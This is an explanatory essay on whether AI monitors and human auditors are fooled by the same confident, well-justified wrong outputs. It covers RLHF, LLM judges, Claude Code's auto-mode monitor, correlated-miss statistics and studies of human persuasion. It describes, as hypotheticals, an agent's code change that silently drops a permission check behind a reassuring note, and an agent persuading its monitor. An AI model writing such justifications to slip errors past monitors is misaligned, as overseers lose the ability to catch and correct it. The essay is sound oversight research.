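# Shared susceptibility of human reviewers and AI monitors to plausible justifications

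## Why human and AI reviewers might accept the same wrong outputs

Companies that deploy AI systems often check the output twice, first with another AI model and then with a person. Shared susceptibility is the possibility that both checks accept the same wrong outputs because those outputs are confident, well explained or familiar in form. To the extent that this happens, the second check adds less safety than a company would expect.

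An agent is an AI model that works through a task over many steps, editing files or running commands. A monitor is a model that reads another model's outputs or actions and flags the bad ones. In a human audit, a person checks all of the same material, a sample of it, or only the part that the monitor has flagged or passed. Monitors exist largely because people can't read fast enough. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes human review falling behind the volume of machine-written text, and teams using a second language model to review it instead.

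Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines AI and human review. By default, it used to ask the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. From August 2026, a model makes those decisions in new sessions on individual and team plans unless the user chooses otherwise, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If the model blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, approvals return to the user. At Adobe and Nuro, which use the tool this way, engineers receive finished pull requests (sets of code changes to review before they are merged into the main codebase).

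OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, involves people differently when it monitors its internal coding agents and long-running sessions. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes the expanded system. One part reads the step-by-step reasoning that a model produces before it acts. Classifiers also monitor the model's internal state and escalate anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page staff.

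A miss is a bad output that a reviewer accepts. Someone who looks only at what the monitor blocked or escalated can't catch the monitor's misses, because they never see them. Someone who reads the finished pull request might. The question of shared susceptibility therefore applies to audits that include outputs the monitor has passed.

### How human approval gets into a model

Developers train AI models in a way that may give them the same weakness as human reviewers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn GPT-3, an OpenAI model that only continued text, into an assistant called InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written,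 then introduced human approval in three steps.

First, OpenAI hired 40 contractors, selected using a screening test, to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Next, the researchers trained a reward model, which learns from human ratings or choices to predict which outputs people will approve. Finally, the assistant answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same procedure but counts the imitation stage as the first step and the comparisons and reward model together as the second.

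The reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. In the standard version, training fits these numbers to the labelers' choices by assuming that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The labeler should pick $a$ half the time if the scores are equal, and about 88% of the time if $a$ leads by 2. For each pair in which the labeler picked $a$, training reduces $-\log \sigma(r(x,a) - r(x,b))$, which widens the gap in $a$'s favour.

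That expression has no term for correctness. The labeler may have chosen $a$ because it was right or because it looked thorough, and the reward model learns something about whichever quality led to the choice. The record of the choice alone does not distinguish the two cases.

Training on approval doesn't necessarily make models worse at getting things right. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the input (21% against 41%). Labelers also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so the method gave people more of what they wanted. Ouyang and colleagues describe what they wanted as "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the labelers and the researchers themselves. But new labelers, who had contributed no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3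 at about the same rate, so the training had evidently captured more than the particular preferences of 40 contractors. This matters here because the person who later audits a model's work will usually have no connection to the people who trained it.

AI developers now collect far more human feedback than they did then. Roughly 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But RLHF has become a smaller part of training. Lambert describes it as one component beside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for results that pass a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. A current model has therefore learned from human approval and other signals, in proportions that outsiders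 mostly don't know.

### Which monitors learn from approval

Of the models that serve as monitors, only a reward model learns directly from human approval. A developer can use one as a monitor by rejecting any output that scores below a threshold. The term also includes models trained on other kinds of labels, though. Lambert describes "outcome" reward models, which learn from labels of correct and incorrect answers, and "process" reward models, which learn from labels on individual steps of reasoning. There is no special reason for a model trained only on automatically verified answers to score a confident tone higher, but when people supply the labels, what the model learns again depends on how they read the answers.

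A general chat model prompted to judge has a looser connection to human preferences. This arrangement is usually called *LLM-as-a-judge*, after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). The paper begins by noting that users strongly preferred chat models trained with RLHF to the base models they were built on, yet standard benchmarks often failed to tell the two apart. Human preference seemed a better measure, and a prompted model could stand in for the humans. One of the prompts tells the model to act as an impartial judge of two answers, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard length and the order of presentation.

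Such a judge is a chat model, and its training probably included RLHF, which rewards responses that people approve of. Developers also choose judges for their agreement with human judgments, which *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) calls a central requirement. When human verdicts are treated as the correct answers, a judge scores higher for repeating a human mistake than for correcting it.

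The monitor in Claude Code belongs in this family, even though Anthropic calls it a classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model, with a fixed prompt. The prompt lists more than twenty kinds of action to block and has slots where users can add their own rules and exceptions. The model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, leaning towards blocking. If it flags something, a second pass reasons about the same material before deciding. The model is instructed to judge what an action does and whether the user authorized it, which is a narrower question than whether an answer is good.

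Some chat models learned partly from AI feedback, where a model does some of the labelers' work by rating outputs against written principles. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, doubt that this does much to reduce the influence of human weaknesses. They checked seven training and design methods for seven general ways of failing, and concluded that RLHF and its AI-feedback counterpart share five of them, including failure when judging an output is not much easier than producing it. Their analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory.

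The remaining kind of monitor is a classifier trained for one task, such as spotting insecure code, on examples labeled good or bad. How much it depends on human approval depends on who or what labeled the examples. A developer who plants known faults in working code knows which examples are bad without asking anyone's opinion. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, by contrast, uses RAGTruth, a collection of AI-written answers in which human annotators marked the errors. Training on labels like these would teach a classifier to find the errors people found and to treat any they overlooked as examples of good answers.

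### A code change that looks safe

Suppose a company's billing site lets customers download their invoices, and an engineer asks an agent to make the downloads faster. The old code fetched the invoice, checked that it belonged to the customer asking for it, and sent the file. The agent's version fetches the invoice through a shared helper function with a cache, a pattern the codebase already uses in a dozen places. The new version loses the permission check, so any customer with a login can now read other customers' invoices.

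The visible tests pass. One downloads a customer's own invoice and another requests an invoice that doesn't exist, but none checks what happens when a customer requests another customer's invoice. The change comes with a short, confident note saying that it is a routine cleanup, doesn't affect access control and is safe to merge.

The note is a justification, meaning text that argues an output or action is correct or permitted. An agent's visible reasoning can also be a justification. The note's confident tone and the code's standard look are acceptance cues, features that make reviewers more likely to approve an output without making it more correct. The tests are real evidence that customers can still get their own invoices. They act as an acceptance cue only when a reviewer treats them as evidence about the permission check, which none of them covered.

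Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, it follows hostile instructions that someone planted in a file or web page, or it pursues a goal of its own. Any of these could explain the invoice change, so the example doesn't require bad intent. The reviewer would see the same code and the same note in each case.

A monitor may not see the change at all. Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic described it, allows edits inside the project folder without consulting the monitor, because people can review them later through version control. A separate monitor for pull requests would see the edit, but perhaps not the note. General-purpose judges read the user's request and the answer, sometimes with a scoring guide or a reference answer, depending on how the check was built. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages before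 its monitor reads the record, so that the agent can't persuade it with lines like "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". OpenAI's monitoring does read a model's reasoning, which may expose a bad plan or supply a good excuse for one. Even without the note, the familiar code and the passing tests could still make the change look correct.

### The argument

An early form of the worry appears in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). The researchers behind it bought their labels from a company called Scale AI, and they warned that it was "perilous" to evaluate the finished model with the same set of people. A good result would show that training had fitted the labelers. It would not show that the labelers' judgements captured what the researchers cared about, and the training itself gave the model a reason to exploit quirks in the labeling. Put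 a monitor and a human auditor where those evaluators stood, and the argument runs as follows:

1. People accept some wrong outputs because of how they are presented.
2. Monitors trained on human approval respond to the same features.
3. Agents optimized for acceptance produce errors that carry those features.
4. So human audits catch few of the monitor's misses.

The premise is that people sometimes accept wrong outputs because of how the outputs are presented, which is a narrower claim than that people make mistakes. An engineer might pass the invoice change because it is late on a Friday or because she has never worked on the billing code, but neither case would support the premise. A supporting case would be one where she would have noticed the missing check if the same code had come without the reassuring note or in a less familiar form.

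A human audit of a monitor is less useful when both make the same mistakes. A monitor that overrates long answers and a person who overrates confident ones are both unreliable, but they would often miss different things, so the audit would still be useful. The premise that they share mistakes covers only monitors that learned from approval. It applies most plainly to a reward model, less directly to a prompted chat model, and may not apply at all to a classifier trained on planted faults.

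Optimization for acceptance means training or selecting outputs by whether a reviewer approves them. RLHF is one form. In a simpler form that needs no training, the agent drafts ten versions of the invoice change and the company keeps the one that the monitor scores highest. If some drafts are obviously wrong and others are wrong but look fine, this selection removes the obviously wrong ones. Reviewers then regularly see plausible errors that they might otherwise seldom encounter. Their shared credulity would matter little if the agent made only obvious errors.

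The conclusion is about the share of bad outputs accepted by the monitor that the auditor then rejects. It can hold even if both reviewers are good at their jobs. Dung and Mai work through the arithmetic for safeguards in general. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, independently, they all fail together once in ten billion times. If they all fail in exactly the same conditions, they fail together one time in ten, and nine of them contribute nothing. Their analysis covers methods for building safe models, not monitoring, but a company that puts a human audit behind a monitor is similarly betting that the two won't miss the same outputs. Suppose the monitor rejects nine bad code changes in ten and the engineer, working alone, would also reject nine in ten. If they would reject the same nine, both approve the tenth, which is the invoice change.

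## What it means for a human audit to add detection

To find out what the audit adds, a company has to measure how far the two reviewers' misses overlap. A reviewer's miss rate is the share of bad outputs that the reviewer accepts, and the joint miss rate is the share that both reviewers accept. The catch rate on the monitor's misses is the share of bad outputs accepted by the monitor that the human then rejects:

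$$\text{catch rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{joint miss rate}}{\text{monitor's miss rate}}.$$

If a monitor and an engineer each reject 90% of bad changes, the share that both miss can be anywhere from 0% to 10%. At 0%, the engineer catches everything the monitor misses, and at 10% she catches none of it. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 1% of bad changes, and she would catch 90% of the monitor's misses, the same share she catches of all bad changes.

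### The joint-miss formula

Misses tend to overlap because some errors are harder to spot than others. Let $x$ be a bad output, $a(x)$ the chance that the monitor misses it and $b(x)$ the chance that the human misses it. These are chances because a model may answer differently on a second run, and because the company might assign a different engineer. Suppose that neither reviewer sees the other's verdict or influences it in any other way. The chance that both miss this particular output is then $a(x)b(x)$, and averaging over all the bad outputs gives

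$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[a(x)b(x)] = \bar a\,\bar b + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b),$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the two reviewers' average miss rates. The last step only uses the definition of covariance, which is the average of the product minus the product of the averages. It is positive if the outputs that tend to get past the monitor also tend to get past the human, and negative if each reviewer is good at what the other is bad at.

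Putting this into the catch rate gives

$$\text{catch rate} = (1-\bar b) - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)}{\bar a}.$$

The term $1-\bar b$ is the share of all errors that the human would catch working alone. A positive covariance lowers the catch rate below this share.

The reasoning comes from software reliability. Engineers of safety-critical systems sometimes ran several separately written versions of the same program, hoping that they wouldn't all fail at once. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that even versions written with no contact between the programmers should fail together more often than independence predicts, unless every input is equally likely to cause a failure. The paper illustrates this with two similar coins, each with a 40% chance of landing tails under some conditions and a 60% chance under others. If both sets of conditions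 are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both do so 26% of the time instead of 25%. The coins don't affect each other, but one landing tails is a sign that the conditions favour tails, just as a miss by the monitor is a sign that the error is hard to detect.

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the versions came from the same pool of programmers, so a single difficulty function covered them. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to versions developed by different methods, which is why the formula above can have a separate $a$ and $b$. It also showed that versions developed by two different methods could, in theory, fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

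### An example with two kinds of error

Suppose that 80% of an agent's errors are plain and 20% are well justified, like the invoice change with its reassuring note. The monitor misses 10% of the plain errors and 70% of the well-justified ones. The human misses 20% and 80%. Within each group, their misses are independent. These rates are invented, but they show how the formula works. Out of 1,000 errors:

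| Kind of error | Errors | Monitor misses | Human then catches | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 800 | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| Well justified | 200 | 140 | 28 | 112 |
| All | 1,000 | 220 | 92 | 128 |

The monitor misses 22% of the errors, and the human would miss 32% if she read all 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss 7.0% of the errors (22% × 32%). The true figure is 12.8%, and the 5.8-point gap is the covariance between their misses. The human therefore catches 42% of the errors the monitor misses, although she would catch 68% of errors overall.

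Well-justified errors make up a fifth of all errors but nearly two thirds of the ones that the monitor misses. The human therefore audits a much harder set of errors than the agent produces overall. If a company tested its engineers on a representative sample of bugs and they caught 68%, that figure would be far too high for the audit, even if the test was flawless. The gap between the two catch rates would change if the agent produced a different mix of errors.

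Independence within each group is a strong assumption. Under the same assumption, a second run of the same monitor would catch 52% of the first run's misses, compared with 42% for the human. In practice, a model that has accepted a code change will often accept it again, because it misses some well-justified errors nearly every time and others hardly ever. If the errors it misses most often are also the hardest for the human, she will catch less than 42%.

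### What software experiments found

The size of the covariance has to be measured, and the best-known early test didn't involve AI. Knight and Leveson (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986) had students at two universities write 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the task with each other, then ran every program on a million test cases.

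Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave correct results on 99% of tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. Some students had made the same mistake while working alone. For example, more than one handled only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second program failed, the first did too.

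Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one application and didn't show that multiple versions were useless. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) makes the same point with another result from the experiment, that the majority answer of three programs was on average about ten times as reliable as the answer of one. The extra programs were still valuable, though correlated failures made them less so than independent failures would have.

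Overlap isn't inevitable either. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied the formula to two ways of finding faults in a single program, which is much closer to a monitor followed by a human audit. Their data came from students who had looked for planted faults in two simulated railway signalling programs with eight faults each; 27 students checked the code and 36 tested what it did. The researchers worked out how often each group missed each fault, multiplied the two rates and averaged the results. In one program, a checker and a tester would both miss 19.9% of the faults, close to the 19.4% that independence predicts. In the other, they would both miss 17.9%, less than the 21.7% that independence predicts.

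The second program did better than independence would predict because checkers and testers had trouble with different things. Across both programs, checkers missed 70% of the faults in code dealing with particular train routes, while testers missed 29%. On the remaining faults, checkers missed 33% and testers 55%. For the invoice change, a model that reads the code and a person who logs in as one customer and tries to download another customer's invoice would be a similar pairing. Two reviewers who both read the code and the note are more likely to resemble the invented example.

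The railway data also show that a calculation with just two groups of errors can be accurate for reviewers who work differently but too optimistic for those who work alike. Using only the average miss rates for the two kinds of fault, Littlewood and colleagues estimated that a checker and a tester would both miss 18.8% of faults, very close to the 18.9% from the fault-by-fault data. For two checkers, the same method gave 20.7%, when the better figure was 24.4%. The averages didn't account for some faults within each group being harder than others for anyone checking code. The same problem could arise with a monitor and a human who review in much the same way, so estimates based on broad categories of error will probably overstate how much the audit adds.

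### Agreement, correlated misses and weak reviewers

A high rate of agreement between a monitor and a human is weak evidence of how many of the monitor's misses the human catches. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 code changes are bad and both reviewers accept all 950 good ones, but the monitor misses 11 of the bad ones and the human misses 16. If none of these misses overlap, the reviewers agree on 97.3% of the changes and the human catches all of the monitor's misses. If the monitor's 11 misses are all among the human's 16, they agree on 99.5% and the human catches none. Most of the agreement comes from the good changes, so the agreement rate differs by only about two percentage points between an audit that catches all of the monitor's misses and one that catches none.

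A low human catch rate on the monitor's misses doesn't prove that human and monitor misses are correlated, either. If every error in the example is well justified, the monitor misses 70% and the human independently misses 80%. So 56% of errors get past both, which is the product of their miss rates, and the covariance is zero. The human catches only 20% of the monitor's misses because she catches only 20% of all errors.

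Zero covariance doesn't rule out a shared weakness. Both reviewers may still be falling for the same justifications, and both might do far better without them. Covariance reveals a shared weakness only when some errors trigger it and others don't. The right response to a low catch rate also depends on its cause. If the human reviewer is good in general but misses what the monitor misses, a different kind of reviewer could help even without being more accurate overall. If she misses most errors of every kind, the company needs a better reviewer or a better way of reviewing.

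### Catches and false alarms

Anyone can raise their catch rate by rejecting more. Someone who rejected 42% of the changes at random would catch 42% of the monitor's misses on average, the same share as the engineer in the example. The two would differ in their false alarms, meaning the good outputs they reject.

Say the company receives 10,000 changes, of which 1,000 are bad, and the monitor passes all 9,000 good ones along with 220 bad ones. If the engineer catches 92 of those 220 and wrongly rejects 5% of the good changes, she raises 450 false alarms. Someone rejecting at random would raise nearly 3,800 false alarms to catch the same 92. One way to compare them is to subtract the false-alarm rate from the catch rate. The engineer then scores 37 percentage points, while random rejection scores zero at any rejection rate.

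Even a skilled audit may not be worth the effort if errors are rare. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 changes are bad and everything else stays the same. The engineer now catches about 9 of the bad changes and raises about 495 false alarms, and someone has to investigate every flag. The company could make the monitor stricter instead. If that catches as many additional errors with fewer false alarms, it is a better use of effort than the human audit, at least for detection.

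### How many independent reviewers a panel is worth

Researchers have measured correlated errors most thoroughly among AI judges. A common way to make an AI judge more reliable is to use several, preferably from different companies, and take a majority vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how much independent information such a panel provides using a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish:

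$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\varphi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. The average of $k$ independent votes has $1/k$ of the variance of a single vote. Correlation multiplies the variance of the average by $1+(k-1)\varphi$, so the panel's average has the same variance as the average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent votes.

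Kohli's panel had nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main test, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to $9/(1+8\times0.391)$, or about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%.

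Newer and more accurate models don't seem to fix this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested AI judges that chose the better of two answers. The first ten judges were five small open-weight models, which anyone can download, each used with two styles of prompt. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the formula, these three are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

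When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult the smaller models had found each item, the correlation among the frontier judges' errors barely changed on that dataset. This suggests that the correlation doesn't arise simply because strong models get the easy items right and only the hard ones are left. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. The experiment doesn't identify the cause.

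*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) had already found this pattern in a much larger comparison of over 350 models, most of them answering multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues note that concurrent work by Goel and colleagues (2025), using a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

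The 60% figure is how often two models chose the same answer on questions both got wrong, so it isn't a joint miss rate. It still bears directly on monitoring, because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer itself will tend to mark that answer as correct. For this reason, judges in the same study overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

The closest AI counterpart to an audit placed behind a monitor is a cascade, in which one model judges every case and passes the ones it is unsure about to another model. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested cascades that began with Jev, a model that returns probabilities without a written explanation. They compared it with three language models that explain their verdicts, expecting the different designs to produce different mistakes. But on Jev's most confident errors, 96%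 of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Even with the best possible rule for when to pass a case on, these cascades beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points.

The effective number measures overlap between judges, and it can be high even when the judges are poor. In the two-group example, the correlation between the monitor's misses and the human's is about 0.30, so together they count as 1.5 reviewers. If every error is well justified, the correlation falls to zero and they count as two, even though the human's catch rate has dropped from 42% to 20%. Hossain and colleagues found something similar in practice. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone, with an effective number of 1.4, was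 still more accurate than a vote of all eleven (93.3% against 91.5%).

These studies also compare AI judges with one another, not with human reviewers, and mostly treat human labels as the correct answers. Kohli, for instance, counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. If some of that disagreement reflects mistakes or odd conventions in the human labels, the judges' errors will look more alike than they are. Rao and Callison-Burch raise this possibility about their finding that, on graded criteria, judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels.

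The opposite problem, in which humans and AI monitors accept the same error, matters more for a human audit. If the same item had misled most of the annotators and all nine of Kohli's judges, the study would have recorded nine correct answers. To measure this overlap, a study needs planted bugs or other errors known in advance, and a record of which ones the monitor and the human each accepted.

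## Why people accept wrong outputs

The first premise is that people sometimes accept wrong outputs because of how they are presented. Persuasion, inattention, or inability could lead an engineer to approve the invoice change, but only persuasion depends on presentation. She is persuaded if she would have asked where the permission check went, but the note assures her that the change doesn't affect access control. She is inattentive if she skims the change because it is the thirtieth that day. She is unable to catch the error, even by reading carefully, if she doesn't know that the shared helper skips the check.

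Each cause calls for a different remedy. If the note persuaded her, the company can hide it until she has reached her own verdict. If she was inattentive, it can send her fewer changes or give her more time. If she doesn't understand the billing code, neither remedy helps much, and the company needs a reviewer who does, or a test that logs in as one customer and requests another customer's invoice.

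In practice the causes compound, because a reviewer who has thirty seconds, or who has never seen the billing code, has little to rely on except the note. An experiment can still isolate persuasion by keeping the error the same and changing the presentation. If reviewers miss the error just as often without the justification, the justification wasn't the cause. If they accept it more often with the justification, the premise holds, even if haste or ignorance made them easier to persuade.

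### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. The models produced news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and crowdworkers marked the errors they noticed. The study covered 1,500 texts, including some written in deliberately simple or complex language. Because the instructions could change how many errors a text really contained, the researchers themselves also checked 300 of the texts for each type of error.

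The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The shortfall was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones. The crowdworkers thought the cautious texts had more factual errors than texts written without any special instruction. By the researchers' count, the cautious texts had fewer, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

Inattention probably isn't the whole explanation. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different prompt as an attention check, and crowdworkers rated them lower over 97% of the time. But the crowdworkers also marked these misplaced answers as less factual, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and that it affects how they judge specific errors.

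The comparison is imperfect because the researchers acted as their own experts and the instructions changed what the texts said as well as how they said it. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the main analysis excludes refusals.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, avoided some of these problems by keeping the model's answer fixed. In their second experiment, 179 people estimated how likely it was that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o were correct. Each answer came with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The researchers spread the three wordings evenly across the questions, so the wording did not indicate whether the answer was right. Each step up in stated certainty still raised people's confidence in the answer, whichever model had written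 it.

### Long explanations and wrong ones

The same experiment varied the length of what people read. Some saw only a statement of about nine words, such as that the model was sure the answer was B. Others saw a short explanation or a long one, which was typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model. People were more confident with short explanations than with the bare statement, and more confident still with long ones.

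Long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People rated a correct answer higher than an incorrect one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with bare statements, where guessing would score 50%. The statistical analysis favoured no real difference between the two.

Most of these people couldn't have checked the answers themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, where they also gave their own answer, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. So they relied on the explanation because they couldn't check the answer, and a longer explanation persuaded them to be more confident.

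*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) examines what people do when an explanation is wrong. In the study, 80 crowdworkers judged whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims to fool a fact-checker, and ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) gave the right verdict on 78% of them. Each of five groups saw different material: the claim alone, ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, explanations arguing for both sides, passages from Wikipedia, or the passages and ChatGPT's explanation together.

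These results can be read as an audit of ChatGPT. A person who disagrees with a wrong verdict has caught an error, and a person who disagrees with a right one has raised a false alarm. (Some groups never saw the verdict, but their answers still agree or disagree with it.) The accuracy figures that Si and colleagues report then become:

| What people saw | Errors caught | False alarms | Difference |
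|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 49% | 39% | 10 points |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 35% | 13% | 22 points |
| Explanations for both sides | 56% | 27% | 29 points |
| Wikipedia passages | 54% | 21% | 33 points |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 43% | 13% | 30 points |

A wrong explanation cut the share of errors people caught from 49% to 35%. Persuasion therefore accounts for about 14 points of the 65% they missed. They would have missed the other 51% or so with no explanation, because they couldn't work out the right answer themselves.

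The explanation reduced false alarms by more than it reduced caught errors. People who saw only the claim caught more errors largely because they disagreed with ChatGPT more often in general. Measured by catches minus false alarms, the explanation made people better judges. Its clearest effect, though, was to make them more likely to accept ChatGPT's claims, whether right or wrong. That is still a problem for an auditor whose job is to find the remaining errors.

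Adding the explanation to the Wikipedia passages seems to have had a similar effect. The share of errors caught fell from 54% to 43%. Inattention seems an unlikely cause, because people took slightly longer per claim (2.7 minutes against 2.5) and mostly said they had relied on the passages. But each group had only 16 people, so the 11-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The explanations contained ChatGPT's verdict, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the verdict. The length results from Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the reasons matter too, since their participants saw the model's answer in every condition but trusted it more when more text accompanied it.

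When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim about a man's death and burial false, then gave details that supported it. A careful reader can catch such a contradiction without knowing anything about the subject. But this works only when the explanation is badly written, and stronger models presumably contradict themselves less often.

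Showing people arguments for both sides helped them catch errors but roughly doubled false alarms, from 13% to 27%. Because ChatGPT was usually right, the added false alarms outweighed the extra errors caught. Overall accuracy works out to about 69%, compared with 74% for people who saw only ChatGPT's own explanation. People mostly went with whichever side had the better argument, and ChatGPT could write convincing arguments for false claims.

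### More time and a search engine

The people in these experiments had little time or little to check against. An auditor with twenty minutes and access to the web might do much better. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confirmation Bias*, as part of research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways for people or weaker models to check systems more capable than themselves.

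Recchia and colleagues began by reanalysing an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. In the transcripts for one of the two tasks, a set of factual exam questions, they found that people who sent more messages tended to be less accurate, although the original result had seemed to show that people could find a model's mistakes by cross-examining it. People who got the answer right had sent an average of 4.5 messages, against 5.6 for those who got it wrong, and accuracy was highest when people sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

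Their explanation is that people answered from their own knowledge when they had it and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody evaluates an argument. For example, an engineer who wrote the billing code would catch the invoice error this way because she already knows where the permission check belongs. But the advantage shrinks as models become able to answer more of the questions their reviewers can answer.

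The reanalysis only partly supports this. People probably ask more when questions are harder, so long conversations could be associated with wrong answers even if questioning the model helps. The pattern also did not appear in the other task, where people answered questions about long stories they had only five minutes to look through. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy "likely contributed" to the earlier results.

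The researchers then ran a preliminary experiment with questions that few participants could answer from memory, about law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. The half of participants who only talked to the model scored 69%, significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its original answers. The other half also read arguments for both options and scored 73%.

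Every participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 (38%) answered it correctly. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) break those 72 down in the extended version of the paper. In 20 cases the model gave the right answer during the conversation, so there was no error left to catch. Another 12 involved lucky guesses, slips or outside knowledge. In the remaining 40, people drew out contradictions, pieced the right answer together from the model's replies, or both. So questioning the model exposed about a fifth of its wrong answers.

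In an exploratory analysis, reading arguments for both options improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong. Unlike in the ChatGPT experiment, there was no matching loss on the questions it had got right. But the overall difference between the two groups wasn't significant.

The main experiment gave people much better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants gave their initial confidence in the two options, read GPT-4's answer and updated their confidence, then spent about 20 minutes researching online before giving a final judgement. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

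After the research, people with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, no better than if they had accepted every answer GPT-4 gave. When GPT-4 was wrong, people were on average more confident in its answer after the research than before, although their confidence rose less than when it was right.

Becoming more confident in a wrong answer after a search can be reasonable in a single case. For example, someone might think an answer is 75% likely to be right, and that a search would turn up a contradiction 40% of the time if the answer is wrong but only 5% of the time if it is right. Their confidence should rise to 83% if the search finds no contradiction and fall to 27% if it finds one. Over many wrong answers, average confidence should fall to about 60% in this example. If the average rises instead, people must be giving the evidence the wrong weight, or the sources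 must be more misleading than people realize.

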